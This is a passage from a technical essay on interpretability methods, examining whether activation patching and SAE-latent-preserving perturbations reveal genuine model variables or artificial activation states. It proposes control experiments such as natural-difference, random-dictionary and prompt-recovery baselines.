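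The two groups also disagree about the size of the GPT-2 effect. The patch made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components usually share a task, and that three components with effects of this size would together reliably flip the answer. They concede that the label "illusory" assumes that components such as MLPs are meaningful units. Rotating the small network's hidden space can make the combined direction the one that carries the signal.

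### Why the residual stream is only partly protected

Makelov and colleagues consider edits to the residual stream less prone to this problem. Information can bypass an MLP through the residual stream, but at a given token and layer, nothing earlier can bypass the stream. They also checked that every direction in GPT-2's stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component. Editing along a direction they found there lowered the correct name's lead by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

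This protection is weaker for a code-preserving search. In subspace patching, the difference between two natural activations determines how far the patch moves, so the patch can move along a dormant direction only if an ignored direction supplies the movement. A search adds $\delta$ directly, so it doesn't need an ignored direction. In the small network, it could add 2 to $h_2$, which gives the activation (1, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The residual stream can contain dormant directions even if it has no ignored ones. Che and Li, who also edit the residual stream, caution that giving latents natural values doesn't guarantee a natural activation overall.

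### When departures from natural activations matter

An activation can be unnatural without being misleading. Patching $h_3$ in the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. But this activation differs from the natural activation (5, 0, 5) only in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) generalise this distinction in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They first show that common edits routinely push activations outside their natural range. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the disc's centre and so outside it. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

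The experiments covered three methods on Llama-family models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching learned subspaces. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. An SAE's reconstruction is therefore not a natural reference point for judging a perturbation.

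Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't change the result of the later computation and the researcher's claim concerns only that result. A code-preserving perturbation that changes the output therefore can't be harmless as a whole, although parts of it can be. It is misleading if it works through a hidden pathway, which is a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the perturbation. In the small network, $h_2$ is such a pathway.

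Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that assigns an activation to class A if any of its three hidden units is active and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class B activations moves both into class A, but one of the shifted activations turns on only a unit that is inactive on every natural example. When they project this activation onto the nearest mixture of the two natural class A activations, all three units switch off and the network no longer assigns it to class A. They take this to confirm that the unnatural state caused the change.

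The projection also turns off the unit through which the other edited activation reaches class A, even though natural class A examples use that unit, so its effect is not specific to hidden pathways. In both cases, the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two class A activations, and the network does not assign that midpoint to class A. Checking which later units are active therefore gives better evidence of a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues also recommend it. After a successful search, one could list the later units that the perturbation activates and look for any that stay inactive across a large sample of ordinary text.

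A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal to their network, the edited activation still gives class A in some contexts, but at a signal strength of 0.9 it gives a third class, while the natural class A activations still give class A. They therefore advise researchers to report how far an edit departs from natural activations and to test it in several contexts.

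The search itself can also discourage unnatural states. Grant and colleagues learn which subspaces to patch using a loss that pulls each patched activation towards an average of natural activations with the intended properties. On artificial data, training on this loss alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training only on the network's behaviour, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. In a Llama-based model, adding a small amount of the loss to the usual objective also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. A code-preserving search could include a similar penalty, but Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may remain even when the distance is smaller.

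### Controls that could separate the readings

Four controls would help to interpret a successful search.

| Control | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Natural differences of equal length | Similar change in output | The model uses information outside the code |
| | Much smaller change in output | The search may depend on an unnatural state |
| Same perturbation on other prompts | Similar effect | The direction has a consistent role |
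| | Little effect | The search may have used a quirk of one prompt |
| Random dictionary | Smaller perturbation is enough | The trained latents capture part of what the output depends on |
| | Equally large perturbation needed | The result reflects only the number of fixed latents |
| Search for a real input | Similar activation and same new output | The dictionary misses a difference that real inputs produce |
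| | No such input found | Weak support for an artificial state |

To compare the searched perturbation with a natural difference between activations, one can subtract the activations of two ordinary prompts, remove the components along the active encoder rows, and scale the result to the searched perturbation's length. If adding this vector to the original activation leaves the latents unchanged, one can compare the two perturbations' effects on the output. One needs to test several lengths, because a short perturbation may have no effect inside an activation plateau.

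Perturbations of equal length can differ in how far they push an activation outside its natural range. Suppose a perturbation of length 10 raises a logit difference by 6, but natural activations have a standard deviation of only 0.5 along its direction. The perturbation then moves the activation by 20 standard deviations. If the response is roughly linear, a movement of one standard deviation changes the logit difference by only 0.3. In that case, the perturbation would reveal a variable that the model uses and the latents don't capture, but it would greatly exaggerate that variable's normal influence. Papers should therefore report the natural spread along the perturbation's direction and the effect of a movement of that size.

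Lee and Heimersheim ran a version of this control when they compared SAE errors with differences between activations, but they studied ordinary reconstruction errors. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent comparison for perturbations that were found by search and leave the latents fixed.

Makelov and colleagues measured their 46.7% effect on prompts with names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used to train the direction. The direction generalised even though it worked through a normally dormant pathway. Success on new prompts shows that an effect isn't a quirk of one prompt, but the perturbation may still put the model in an artificial state.

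Failure on new prompts isn't decisive either, because a perturbation that restores "Mary" may depend on a direction specific to that name, in which case we shouldn't expect it to restore "Alice". The fairest test would use new sentences that call for the same change in the answer. Cui and colleagues don't report such a test for their recovery results.

Any dictionary with few active latents, even a random one, leaves most directions free to perturb. A search could therefore succeed easily on an SAE that had learned nothing useful, so a high success rate on a trained SAE doesn't by itself show that training missed anything in particular.

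*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides suitable baselines by training SAEs with some of their weights held at or near their random starting values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

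| SAE | Variance explained, JumpReLU | Editing score, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

The figures are for 160 active latents, except that the frozen decoder's range also includes results with more active latents. Partly random SAEs can come close to trained ones on standard tests, and the soft-frozen decoder matches trained SAEs at editing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does not test code-preserving perturbations, but the same comparison between partly random and trained SAEs would work for them.

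The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because the encoder rows determine which perturbations leave the latents fixed. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still learns its encoder, so its encoder rows may reflect real structure in the activations. Experimenters would need to compare trained and frozen-encoder SAEs with the same number of active latents, measuring either the smallest perturbation that changes the answer or the share of the output gradient that remains after projecting out the active latents' encoder rows. If holding the trained latents fixed left 60% of the gradient's length, their encoder rows would account for 64% of its squared length. With 160 active latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, rows unrelated to the gradient would account for about 7%.

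The dimension count can't replace this experiment. A latent is usually active because its encoder row points partly along the activation, so even a random encoder's active rows will tend to share that direction. If the output gradient also points partly along the activation, these rows will capture more than 7% of the gradient's squared length. Thresholds also differ between the SAEs, so it would be useful to run the comparison first with only the active latents fixed and then with the full code fixed. Cui and colleagues report no random-dictionary control. The closest published test is Makelov and colleagues' random MLP, which raised doubts about what their search had found.

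Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost surely match no prompt exactly, and they also tested this directly. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that matches. On three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it recovered the prompts behind natural activations but failed at the first token on every steered activation. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model continued it normally.

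The lack of an exact match is little evidence about a particular perturbation, because the proof also covers steps too small to affect the output. It is more useful to look for an input that has the same code at every relevant token, produces the new output, and has an activation that differs from the original in roughly the direction of $\delta$. Finding one would be the strongest evidence for a missing variable, but a failed search would be weak evidence against it, since the search could easily miss a suitable sentence.

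A less demanding approach is to save activations from a large body of text and read the passages whose activations lie furthest along the perturbation's direction, positive or negative. If those passages share a recognisable property, the direction may represent a feature that the SAE latents do not capture. Makelov and colleagues examined their residual-stream direction on web text this way and also identified the attention heads that write to it. There appears to be no published analysis of this kind for a perturbation that keeps SAE latents fixed.
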